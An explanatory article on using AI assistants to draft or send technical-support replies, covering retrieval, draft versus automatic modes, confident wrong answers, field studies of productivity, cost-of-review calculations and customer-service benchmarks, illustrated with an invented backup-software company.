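# Using AI to answer routine technical-support questions: drafting, checking and confident wrong answers

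## How support teams use AI to answer customers

Much of technical support is answering the same questions repeatedly, such as how to move a program to a new computer or where a setting went after an update. Many companies now give part of this work to an AI assistant built on a language model, a program that produces text after training on a very large amount of it. The assistant searches the company's documentation and writes a reply. In some teams a support worker reads the reply before it goes out, while in others it goes straight to the customer.

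Customer-service teams already commonly use AI. In Salesforce's *State of Service* survey of 3,075 customer-service staff in 13 countries, conducted in March and April 2026, 85% said their organization used AI in some form. Two thirds said their organization used software that takes actions as well as writing text, up from 39% a year before. Salesforce sells such software and the survey relies on employees' accounts of their workplaces, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the increase is hard to doubt.

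### One ticket, from arrival to closure

Ward (2026) recalls in *Helping the helpdesk* that at a typical IT helpdesk as late as 2021, a user submitted a ticket, someone on the team eventually fixed the problem, and the team moved on to the next ticket. A ticket is one customer's question or problem, with all the messages about it.

In this example, a company sells a backup program that copies customers' files to the company's servers. (The company, its customers and all its figures are invented.) A customer asks how to move the program to a new laptop. A support worker opens the ticket, looks up which version the customer has, and searches the knowledge base, which is the company's store of help articles, manuals, policies and past solutions. The worker finds an article on changing computers, removes the steps that don't apply, sends the rest, and closes the ticket when the customer replies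 that it worked. If the article had not covered the case, the worker would have escalated the ticket, which means passing it to someone with more knowledge or authority.

*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) divides answering a support request into six stages: understanding the request, gathering data, formulating a solution, approving it, communicating it and closing the case. When one person does everything, the approval stage is hard to notice because the worker checks the answer while writing it. When software writes the answer, somebody has to decide whether to keep the approval stage.

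A closed ticket also doesn't always mean the problem was solved. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 680,676 support chats on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In 43% of them, the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. People working without AI had handled the large majority of those chats. Support teams call such a return a repeat contact and treat it as a sign that the first answer failed.

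The laptop question is routine because many customers ask it, the answer is already written down, and that answer is the same for everyone with the same version and the same kind of computer. The worker can give it without special permission and without making an exception for anyone. When Alibaba introduced its AI assistant, it similarly allowed the software to handle standardized issues and sent everything else to people. Standardized chats made up less than a tenth of the total in August 2024, though the share would probably be larger with today's models. A question can be routine, in the sense of being predictable, even if a wrong answer would do a lot of damage.

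### How the software gets from a question to a draft

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that this kind of prediction can produce accurate text but also text that is false or contradicts itself. On its own, a model can draw only on what it learned in training, which may include a good deal about backup programs in general, very little about one company's program, and nothing about updates released after training ended. It can still produce a menu path that looks right, because most menu paths look alike.

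The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the language model to write from. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) credits researchers at Meta with introducing the technique in 2020. It describes RAG as joining two tools with opposite weaknesses, since a search engine cannot compose an answer and a language model writes fluently but may get the facts wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, compares adding retrieval to letting a student bring the book into the exam.

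The process has four steps. It starts with the question, which is the customer's message plus anything the system attaches, such as the product version on file.

The software then searches the knowledge base. It has already cut the knowledge base into short passages and turned each one into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages about similar things. It now turns the question into numbers by the same method and looks for the passages whose lists are closest. The language model plays no part in this basic form of search, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes. In newer designs, the model chooses what to look for and which search tool to use.

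The third step is to put the best-matching passages into the model's input along with the question. In the fourth step, the model writes the draft.

The search can only find what the company has put in its knowledge base. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a knowledge base at the travel company Airbnb that combines customer guides and lists of common questions with internal policies, past cases and live details such as the status of a reservation. They tested their search on ten thousand documents. In a collection that large, some pages will be older than others, and an old page can still closely match the subject of a question. If the search returns the wrong page, the model will still use it to write a clear, well-organized reply.

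### Draft mode and automatic mode

In draft mode, the AI assistant proposes a reply and a support worker decides what to send. The Airbnb system worked this way in a trial with 40 support workers. For each customer message, it showed two candidate replies, and the worker marked which was better, whether to use it, and whether the passages it was based on were relevant. The worker could also flag policies or know-how that the search had missed.

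Wulf and colleagues describe a Salesforce product that suggests replies, which the worker can edit or send with one click. Both count as human approval, though sending with one click may involve very little reading. The researchers rate this arrangement as the most demanding per reply, because a person has to scrutinize every one, and recommend it for smaller queues and riskier subjects.

In automatic mode, the reply goes to the customer without a person reading it first. Wulf and colleagues would fully automate only repetitive, well-defined tasks where a mistake is minor and easy to undo. They also ask for accuracy above 95%, a threshold based on their judgement rather than on measurement.

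At many companies, the AI assistant answers first and hands the conversation to a person when something goes wrong. In the Salesforce survey, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI said they let customers ask for a person at any point. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% called a route to a person essential. A worker supervising the AI can also step in. At Alibaba, each AI-handled chat had a designated worker who could take it over, but who was also answering other customers. Because nobody can watch several conversations closely, Alibaba added monitoring software that flagged the chats most likely to fail.

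The software can also trigger the hand-over when a confidence score drops too low. Wulf and colleagues give the example of ServiceNow, a maker of workplace software, whose chatbot typically passes a conversation on when its score falls below about 60%. The score reflects how firmly the software has matched the customer's message to a known type of request, so even a perfectly described problem can get a high score and a wrong answer, with no hand-over.

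A reply is sent in draft mode if a support worker reads it before the customer does, and in automatic mode if not, even when a worker is standing by.

Teams also move from one mode to the other over time. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first suggested the next step to support workers, who accepted or corrected it. Those corrections then trained a second model to estimate which suggestions the system could safely carry out alone. The system eventually automated 45% of sessions and left uncertain decisions to staff.

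### Confident wrong answers

A confident wrong answer is a false or harmful reply worded as assuredly as a correct one. NIST uses the term confabulation for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", which most people call hallucination. The two terms don't mean quite the same thing. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) defines hallucination as text unsupported by the data the model was given, in training or afterwards, and adds that a model can stay faithful to its data and still be factually wrong. By that definition, a reply copied accurately from an outdated manual is not a hallucination, though it makes no difference to the customer who follows it.

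Support teams therefore need to distinguish a grounded reply, which is supported by the passages the model received, from a correct one, which is true for this customer, with this product, today. *Hallucination-Free?* describes a legal research tool that based its answer on a real court decision that was still valid. That decision described an older ruling, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had since overturned. The link worked, but the answer was wrong about the law. The paper uses "grounded" more strictly, to mean supported by the law that governs the question. Computer scientists generally mean only that the sources support the text, whether or not those sources are good, and that is the sense that matters for RAG.

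An answer can cite a source and still be wrong. *PageRecall* (2026) tested software that answers questions about scientific papers and used a language model to check whether the cited page supported each answer. Among multiple-choice answers, 22 of the 25 supported ones were correct, as were 15 of the 16 unsupported ones. These samples are very small, and the model may have learned some of the scientific answers in training, which is much less likely for questions about a company's own settings menu.

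### Why technical support is exposed

A technical reply can be mostly right and still be useless. If the fourth of five steps names a folder that does not exist on the customer's computer, the other four steps won't solve the problem.

Version differences are the worst problem, because an answer can be correct for one version and wrong for the next. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. One of its components gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1, so the setting doesn't exist in version 2.0. When the researchers asked an ordinary RAG system for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, below all the later pages that describe the setting. Across 869 questions about multi-version software documentation, ordinary RAG answered between 34% and 58% correctly,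 depending on the language model. The researchers chose the questions to probe this weakness, so ordinary RAG should do better on a normal support queue. But the questions customers send in the week after a major update may be similar to those in the test.

Customers are badly placed to notice a wrong answer, because they write to support when they don't know the answer themselves and can judge only the writing. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that users take fluent, coherent text as a sign of reliability even when the reasoning is shallow. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong on half of its six questions and let them look things up elsewhere. Some participants checked everything and others never checked. People also agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style, the style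 most companies want in their support replies.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people discuss reasoning problems with an AI that, in one condition, always argued for the wrong answer. The AI persuaded participants 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not. These percentages won't carry over to customer support, because no support team instructs its software to argue for falsehoods. The effect of feedback probably will, though support customers get their feedback by trying the instruction. They notice a wrong menu path at once and lose only a minute, but they find out that an instruction to delete something was wrong only after they have deleted it.

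### The backup program and the invented team

A second customer of the invented company writes that the backup program stopped syncing (copying new files to the company's servers) right after an update to version 5.

The knowledge base has a help page on this exact symptom, written for version 4. It recommends deleting the program's cache, a working folder, and restarting the program. That was good advice in version 4, because the program could rebuild everything in the folder. In version 5, the folder holds files that the program has not uploaded yet, some of which may exist nowhere else. This customer's files have been piling up there since the update because syncing has stopped.

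The ticket looks routine by every test a support team normally applies. Many customers report the same problem, the company has an official page on it, and the customer's description matches that page almost word for word. Someone who worked on version 5 would see the danger immediately, but the customer has no reason to suspect any.

The company's support team gets 1,000 drafts a week from its AI assistant. Of these, 40 contain a material error, meaning one that could leave the customer's problem unsolved or make it worse. The other 96% are sound, just above the threshold that Wulf and colleagues set for full automation. In automatic mode, all 40 faulty replies would reach customers every week. In draft mode, the number depends on the catch rate, which is the share of faulty drafts that a check stops or corrects. At a catch rate of one half, 20 would still reach customers. The faulty drafts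 are unmarked and read just like the other 960.

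## What AI drafts change in speed and quality

Three large field studies have measured the effect of giving a company's support workers AI drafts. In all three, workers answered faster and customers reacted at least as well as before, on average. New and weaker workers gained the most, while in two of the studies the best workers did slightly worse on some measures. It is much less clear whether the replies became more correct, because none of the main measures is a count of false statements sent to customers.

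### The three workplaces

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Of the three workplaces, this one is closest to technical support. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions about payroll, taxes and logins in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The AI assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documentation. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT language model. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT came out.

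Only two people ran the training for the tool, so workers on the same team got access on different dates. This let the researchers compare each worker's results before and after getting access with those of colleagues who did not have the tool. Managers chose who went first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but the results were similar for 22 workers the company had picked at random for a pilot.

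*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers, chosen at random. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. They handled refunds, exchanges and shipping fees on Taobao, in chats of about eight minutes that followed set procedures. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore. The later Alibaba system that Wang and colleagues studied answered some customers itself.

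Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, analysed 256,934 conversations from December 2020 to November 2021 at a firm they call Company X. The firm switched on AI suggestions for different workers on different dates, and workers' experience, workload and earlier response times did not predict who got them first. The study covered 138 workers, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the findings from the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

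### How much faster

At the software company, the AI assistant raised the number of issues a worker resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Nearly all of the gain came from workers completing about 15% more chats per hour, because the average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter and workers took on more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from a base of 82%, an increase that could be due to chance.

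At Company X, workers with the tool replied to each customer message 22% faster.

The time saved at the software company also depended on how common the question was. Chats about the two most common subjects, payroll and account access, made up half of the total and became about 10% shorter. Chats about moderately rare questions shortened the most, by 14%, and those about the rarest shortened by 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that even a novice knows how to reset a password, so a draft saves little time there. For very rare problems, the software had few past conversations to learn from. A team that wants drafts mainly for routine questions should expect time savings closer to 10% than 14%.

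### Access and use

Workers given an AI tool don't always use it. At Alibaba, the average worker with access used a suggestion in 28.7% of the day's chats, while 17.9% of workers never used one and 6.2% used one every time. Ni and colleagues therefore report the effect of access separately from the effect of using the suggestions.

The effect of access is the average difference in outcomes between workers who got the tool, whether or not they used it, and workers who did not. This is what a manager can expect from switching the tool on. The effect of use is the estimated change if a worker went from using suggestions in none of their chats to using them in every chat.

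To answer the second question, the researchers divided the effect of access by the amount that access increased use. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because newer and lower-rated workers used the tool more. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and use by about 23 percentage points, so the estimated effect of full use is 0.042 ÷ 0.228, or 0.184 points. This method assumes that access makes no difference to workers who ignore the tool, and the researchers found no effect among those who never used it. Since few workers used suggestions in every chat, the figures for full use are an extrapolation.

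The table gives both effects as Ni and colleagues estimated them.

| Measure | Typical value | Effect of access | Effect of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | up 0.04 | up 0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | down 1.2 points | down 5.4 points |
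| Repeat contacts within three days | 38% | no significant change | no significant change |

The experiment found no significant change in the rate of repeat contacts, and it included enough chats to rule out that access raised or lowered the rate by more than about half a percentage point.

At Taobao, access to AI drafts cut about three seconds from identifying the issue and five from the whole chat. Taobao receives some 400,000 of these requests a day, so five seconds each comes to about 550 hours of chat a day. For a team that answers 1,000 customers a week, like the invented backup company's, it comes to less than an hour and a half a week. Saving 3.7 minutes per chat, as at the software company, would save the same team about 60 hours a week. Drafts seem to save far more time where workers spend a long time diagnosing problems than where they follow a short script.

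Two of these studies used models from before ChatGPT, and the third used one from early 2024. Current models write and diagnose much better, so they would probably save more time.

### Who gains and who loses

At the software company, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more issues per hour with the AI assistant, and less skilled and less experienced workers overall gained about 30%. Workers with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months and no assistant. The most skilled fifth resolved no more issues per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

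The software's training probably explains much of this. Its makers trained it on past conversations, marking those from top performers, so its suggestions passed the best workers' methods on to everyone else but offered the best workers little new. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the drafts may also have distracted these workers, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Top workers increased their use of suggestions as fast as everyone else, even though they had less to gain.

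Zhang and Narayandas also found that response times fell further for workers with less than about six months' experience than for the rest. Only the newer workers had a clear improvement in customer sentiment (how positive customers' messages were).

The differences at Alibaba look sharper. Access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points in the top fifth and did not change significantly in any other group.

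Part of this is probably regression to the mean. The researchers sorted workers by their ratings over the previous four weeks, when customers rated only about 15% of chats. The bottom fifth must have included some ordinary workers who had a bad month, and their ratings would have recovered without the tool. Among workers who got the tool, the bottom fifth's average rose from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the gain that the researchers attribute to the tool. They adjust for the individual worker, the day and some features of the workload, but list no adjustment for how each fifth's ratings would have changed without it. It is easier to believe that the tool raised the bottom fifth's ratings than that it raised them by this much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same problem in their own productivity figures and found no strong sign of it.

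Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how Alibaba's best workers handled several chats at once, which could explain the loss among them, if it is real. With full use, the top fifth spent an estimated 27% more time away in other conversations, though that estimate is statistically weak. They also took 9% longer to reply, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Worse suggestions don't seem to be the cause, since the suggested issue type matched the one the worker finally recorded about as often for the best workers as for the weakest group.

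The "top performers" in the study were the best of a group with less than a year's experience, so it doesn't show how drafts would affect someone who has supported the same product for a decade. A manager could reasonably start with newer staff, let the strongest workers choose whether to use drafts, and review each group's results separately.

### What workers learned from the drafts

Workers who rely on drafts might stop learning to answer questions themselves. The software company's data allow a partial test of this, because the AI assistant sometimes crashed and workers had to answer without its suggestions.

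During outages of the AI tool, workers still finished chats faster than they had before the company introduced it. The improvement was small if the outage came a month after a worker first got access and larger after three months, which suggests that they were learning. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start were faster during outages, but those who had mostly ignored them were no faster than before.

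Outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the chats that fell during an outage may have been unusual. The workers had learned to finish chats sooner, but chat length was the main measure available at this level of detail, so it is unclear from these data whether they had also learned the right answers.

### How often drafts went out unedited

In draft mode, workers are supposed to catch the errors, so how they use the drafts matters. At the software company, they followed 38% of suggestions on average, either copying the text or typing something very close to it. Those who followed the most suggestions in their first month increased the number of issues they resolved per hour by close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest.

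Alibaba recorded whether workers edited the AI's suggestions before sending them. On an average worker's day, they sent a suggestion unchanged in 21.9% of chats and an edited one in 7.0%. Counting every chat equally, which gives busy workers more weight, the figures are 17.1% and 4.4%. Over the four weeks, the share of chats with an unchanged suggestion rose steadily, while the share with an edited one stayed about the same. Workers may have sent more suggestions unchanged out of trust, habit or fatigue as they got used to the tool.

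Workers may have read a draft and sent it unedited because it was good, but there is some sign that they were not very selective. They used 22.8% of suggestions whose issue type matched the one they recorded at the end of the chat, and 19.1% of those that didn't match. The second figure is the study's closest measure of how often workers sent errors, but it isn't an error rate, because the researchers identified issue types by keyword search and counted many harmless, generic suggestions as mismatches. Workers took roughly six to eight seconds to decide on a suggestion.

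Alibaba surveyed workers five months later, and about two thirds of the 834 who replied said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy. The chat records don't clearly support this, because workers used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open. At Company X, workers became a little more likely to copy a suggestion word for word as they handled more conversations in a day. They were less likely to copy one when the customer had just come from a chatbot that hadn't understood the customer.

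### Why a faster, better-liked reply can still be wrong

Customers often rate a chat before they can tell whether the answer worked, so they can judge mainly its speed and tone, and AI drafts help with both. At the software company, once workers had the tool, customers wrote more positive messages and asked for a manager almost a quarter less often. The resolution rate and customer satisfaction in the company's own surveys barely changed.

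At Alibaba, ratings rose, but just as many customers came back with the same issue. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the company's rules on remedies. The assistant helped workers find the problem and describe the remedy, but it gave them no new remedies to offer. Zhang and Narayandas similarly found that customers with repeat complaints got faster replies but were barely happier, because the cause was often a recurring fault such as failed deliveries. Automatic mode can have the same limit. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes an experiment in which software handled some chats under human supervision. Those chats became faster, but the customers' experience did not improve.

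Resolution measures are closer to measuring correctness, but they are also indirect. The software company used an algorithm to score each worker's resolution rate from chat text and customers' later contacts. Alibaba counted customers who returned within three days. Neither method involves checking the answer against the product, and customers who give up or haven't yet discovered the damage don't return. The average could also stay the same while some replies got better and others got worse.

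A chat can count as a success on every measure in these three studies even if its advice makes a customer lose a file. Suppose a customer of the invented backup company gets the old advice to delete the cache folder. The reply arrives in two minutes and is friendly and clear. The customer deletes the folder and restarts the program. It starts syncing again, so they give the chat five stars. A month later, they look for a file whose only copy was in that folder.

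The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had a fairly stable product and a stable set of questions. Where a product changes quickly, they write, an AI assistant might help by bringing new practices together, or it might spread outdated ones from its training data. Their 15% figure is therefore a poor guide to the week after a major update.

The drafts at Alibaba also led customers to write shorter messages, send fewer pictures and more often just confirm what the worker had said. That may simply be convenient for a refund, but in technical support an unsent picture might have shown the version number.

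Even so, AI drafts may well make support more accurate, especially for new workers, who make many mistakes themselves. To judge whether adopting drafts was a good idea, the hypothetical team would need to know how many errors its workers made when they wrote every reply themselves, and how many of the 40 faulty drafts a week they now catch.

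## Choosing which questions AI may draft or answer alone

The invented backup company, whose AI assistant writes 1,000 drafts a week, can let the assistant answer some tickets in automatic mode, have support workers review its drafts for others, and keep it away from the rest. The choice depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Sorting the tickets

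For each type of ticket, a team can ask how likely a wrong answer is, how much harm it would do, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether anyone would notice the error. The table gives rough estimates for four of the company's tickets.

| Ticket | Chance of a wrong answer | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | Very low | A few more minutes locked out | Yes | The customer, at once |
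| Explaining a billing rule | Moderate | An unexpected charge | Yes, with a refund | The customer, on the next bill |
| Recovering lost files | High | Files gone for good | Usually not | Perhaps nobody for months |
| Syncing stopped after the update | Apparently low | Files gone for good | Usually not | Perhaps nobody for months |

Software can predict some AI errors. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that sorts e-commerce labelling tasks before a language model does them. It marked 22% of 1,405 test cases as ambiguous and routed them to people. The basic model would have got only 40% of those right, compared with 75% to 77% of the others. Using a second model that reasons at greater length would not have helped, since it got only 34% of the ambiguous cases right.

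A system like this would probably miss the sync ticket, because nothing about the ticket looks ambiguous. But a support worker who has never heard of the change in version 5 can still see that the draft tells a customer to delete a folder. So it makes sense to sort replies as well as questions. An ordinary question can get a dangerous answer, and it is much easier to notice that a reply involves deleting or paying for something than to notice that it is wrong.

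Errors that nobody notices also repeat. A wrong menu path brings complaints the same day, and someone corrects it. But if 20 customers a week get wrong advice about syncing and the first of them discovers a missing file after four weeks, about 80 will have received that advice by then.

### When a review is worth its cost

A team can turn these judgements into a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a draft contains a material error, L the average loss when a faulty draft reaches the customer, d the catch rate, and c the cost of one review. An unreviewed draft costs p × L on average. A reviewed draft costs c, plus the loss from the errors that reviewers miss, which is (1 − d) × p × L. Review therefore pays when

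d × p × L > c

The left-hand side is the average loss that one review prevents. L accounts for how much harm a wrong answer does, whether the harm can be reversed, and how likely anyone is to notice the error. It should also include the customer's losses, because otherwise the company will tend to automate the answers whose damage falls on customers.

Suppose reviewers at the backup company catch half of all faulty drafts, and each review takes about two minutes of a worker's time, which costs $0.90. These figures and those in the three cases below are invented.

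For password resets, 0.5% of drafts are wrong, and the average loss from a wrong one is $20. Reviewing a draft costs 90 cents and prevents an average of five cents of loss, so it isn't worth doing. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only ten cents. Review would be worth its cost only if the average loss exceeded $360. The loss might be that large if a reset link went to someone trying to steal the account, so requests with any doubt about identity belong in a different category.

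For questions about a billing rule, 4% of drafts are wrong, and the average loss from an error is $60. A review costs $0.90 and prevents $1.20 of loss, so it is narrowly worth doing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that the most common rule violation in simulated customer service was getting charges or refunds wrong. The billing drafts here are 96% accurate, which would meet the 95% threshold for full automation that Wulf and colleagues propose. A single accuracy threshold works poorly because it ignores the cost of errors.

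When a question is about lost data, 8% of drafts are wrong and each wrong draft costs $500 on average, so an unreviewed draft costs an average of $40. Review cuts that loss to $20, or $20.90 including the cost of the review. The rule clearly favors review, but it compares a reviewed draft only with an unreviewed one. A skilled worker who writes the reply from scratch costs $8 and makes a material error 2% of the time, which adds an average loss of $10. The total is $18, which is $2.90 less than the reviewed draft.

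| Ticket | Unreviewed draft | Reviewed draft | Skilled worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | $0.10 | $0.95 | more than $8 |
| Billing rule | $2.40 | $2.10 | more than $8 |
| Lost data | $40.00 | $20.90 | $18.00 |

A team that can't review every draft has to choose which ones to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues against choosing only the drafts most likely to be wrong, because some errors do little harm and a reviewer may be unable to fix others. In a test on public data, ranking answers by the value of reviewing them did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another. The result depended on assumptions about which errors a reviewer could fix, so it is fairly weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound and follows from the cost rule.

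*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a more general version of the rule for software that reads financial documents. The software accepts a document automatically if its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the losses from accepted documents, the losses that remain after review, and the cost of the reviews. A cap on reviews reflects how many reviewers are available.

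The paper also proposes measuring how often reviewers "correct" something that was already right. The simple rule leaves out such mistakes, which could easily matter for the billing question. If reviewers spoiled one in every hundred correct drafts, at the same $60 each, they would add about 58 cents of loss per draft. Review saves only 30 cents per draft, so the company would do better without review.

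One could also reasonably object to including irreversible harm in an average at all. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time can still have a good average. The backup company could do the same by banning instructions to delete anything from automatic replies, regardless of the calculation's result. This seems sensible, because the company doesn't really know the value of L.

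### Which numbers are hardest to know

Review time is easy to measure. The error rate, p, takes more work because experts have to grade a random sample of drafts. It can also change overnight, as it did when version 5 made the old sync advice dangerous. A team that measured p for sync questions a week before the update would have concluded that they were ideal for automatic mode.

The catch rate is harder to measure because a missed error looks the same in the records as a correct reply. To estimate it, the team has to plant known errors or recheck a sample of replies.

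The average loss, L, is probably the hardest number to estimate. An average of $500 for lost data might mean that nine customers in ten have another copy of their files and lose nothing, while the tenth loses $5,000. If the company received ten such tickets a week and sent the drafts unreviewed, it would cause one $5,000 loss about every three months. A quarter could easily pass without one, and the team would then estimate L at zero.

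Rough figures are often enough, though. Even if the company had underestimated the loss from password errors by a factor of ten, it would still be right not to review those drafts. The decision about lost data is more sensitive to the figures, since a catch rate above about 57%, or an average loss below about $355, would make the reviewed draft cheaper than the skilled worker.

### A simulated technical-support desk

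Public tests of AI models can give a team a first idea of how often a model fails when it works alone. Several of the most relevant come from Sierra, which sells customer-service AI. In its original test, *τ-bench* (2024), a model deals with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a test of technical support at a mobile phone company, usually called τ²-Bench Telecom.

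In the telecom test, the customer has to act too. A second language model plays the customer, who has a simulated phone. The AI under test can look up and change the customer's account, for instance to enable roaming, but it can't touch the phone. If airplane mode is on, the AI has to get the customer to turn it off. Each of the 114 tasks combines two to nine small faults. Some of the simulated customers are comfortable with technology, while others are anxious, know little about phones and share information only when asked. The AI passes if the service works at the end, however the conversation went.

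When the test came out in June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four models, solved 49%. Barres and colleagues also ran a version in which the AI operated the phone itself. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher in that version and o4-mini scored 25 points higher, so a good part of the difficulty came from guiding another person. Both models failed nearly every task that needed more than seven actions.

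The top score on this test was 99.1% on 23 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a page run by an independent testing firm. The firm gives each model three attempts at every task, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so this score means about three failures in 342 attempts. Developers have had the tasks for more than a year and may have trained models on similar ones, but the score is still strong evidence that AI can talk a customer through a series of phone settings.

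Real customers may be harder to help than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong than the people did. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an AI's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests with people, simulated customers made the AI look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

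This problem may be smaller in the telecom test, because the simulated phone limits what the customer can do or report. In samples of conversations that Barres and colleagues checked, the simulated customer made mistakes in 16% of the telecom conversations and 40% of the shop ones. Still, real customers sometimes say they have restarted a phone when they haven't.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

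A support team gets the same question from many customers, so one correct answer is weak evidence that an AI can handle that question reliably. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of this reliability called pass^k, the chance that an AI succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged across tasks.

To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run the task n times and count the successes, s. They then divide the number of ways to choose k attempts from the s successes by the number of ways to choose k attempts from all n. If an AI succeeds in three attempts out of four, its pass^1 is 75%. There are six ways to pick two of the four attempts, and three of them contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 50%. Its pass^4 is zero because one of the four attempts failed.

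Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code because a programmer can run several versions and keep one that works. But when the AI answers alone, each customer gets whichever answer it happens to produce.

Two AIs with the same average accuracy can also cause very different amounts of trouble. If one always fails on the same questions, the team can find those questions and give them to people, but no list of safe questions will help with an AI that fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that consistency had improved little in models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, although accuracy had risen a lot. They point out that a system that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

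The newest models may be more consistent. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, a test of data analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 62.5% of the tasks in all five attempts. No model averaged more than 71.3% on single attempts, so its single-attempt average was at most nine points higher than its five-attempt score.

Before allowing automatic mode for a type of question, the backup company could ask the AI assistant the same question several times in different words. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still make mistakes when only the wording of an instruction changes.

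### Banking support with 698 documents

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test around an imaginary bank. The AI has to use a knowledge base of 698 documents to complete 97 support tasks for simulated customers. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions in the bank's systems, and one task requires 33 actions. The AI also has to learn from the documents which of the bank's tools exist. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a task counts as solved only if the bank's records are right at the end, however convincing the conversation was.

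In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order matters. Many models handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

In March 2026, the best result on a single attempt was GPT-5.2's, which solved 25.5% of the tasks. The same setup solved only 9.3% of them four times in a row. GPT-5.2 with a different search tool had the best four-in-a-row result, 13.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a model with a 25.5% success rate would have solved only about 0.4% of them four times in a row. GPT-5.2 must therefore have been fairly dependable on a small group of tasks and almost always failed at many others.

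Shi and colleagues also gave the models exactly the documents each task required, so they didn't have to search. The best score on one attempt rose to 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 24.7% when it had to search. Better search would have helped, but most of the failures came from how the models used the right documents once they had them.

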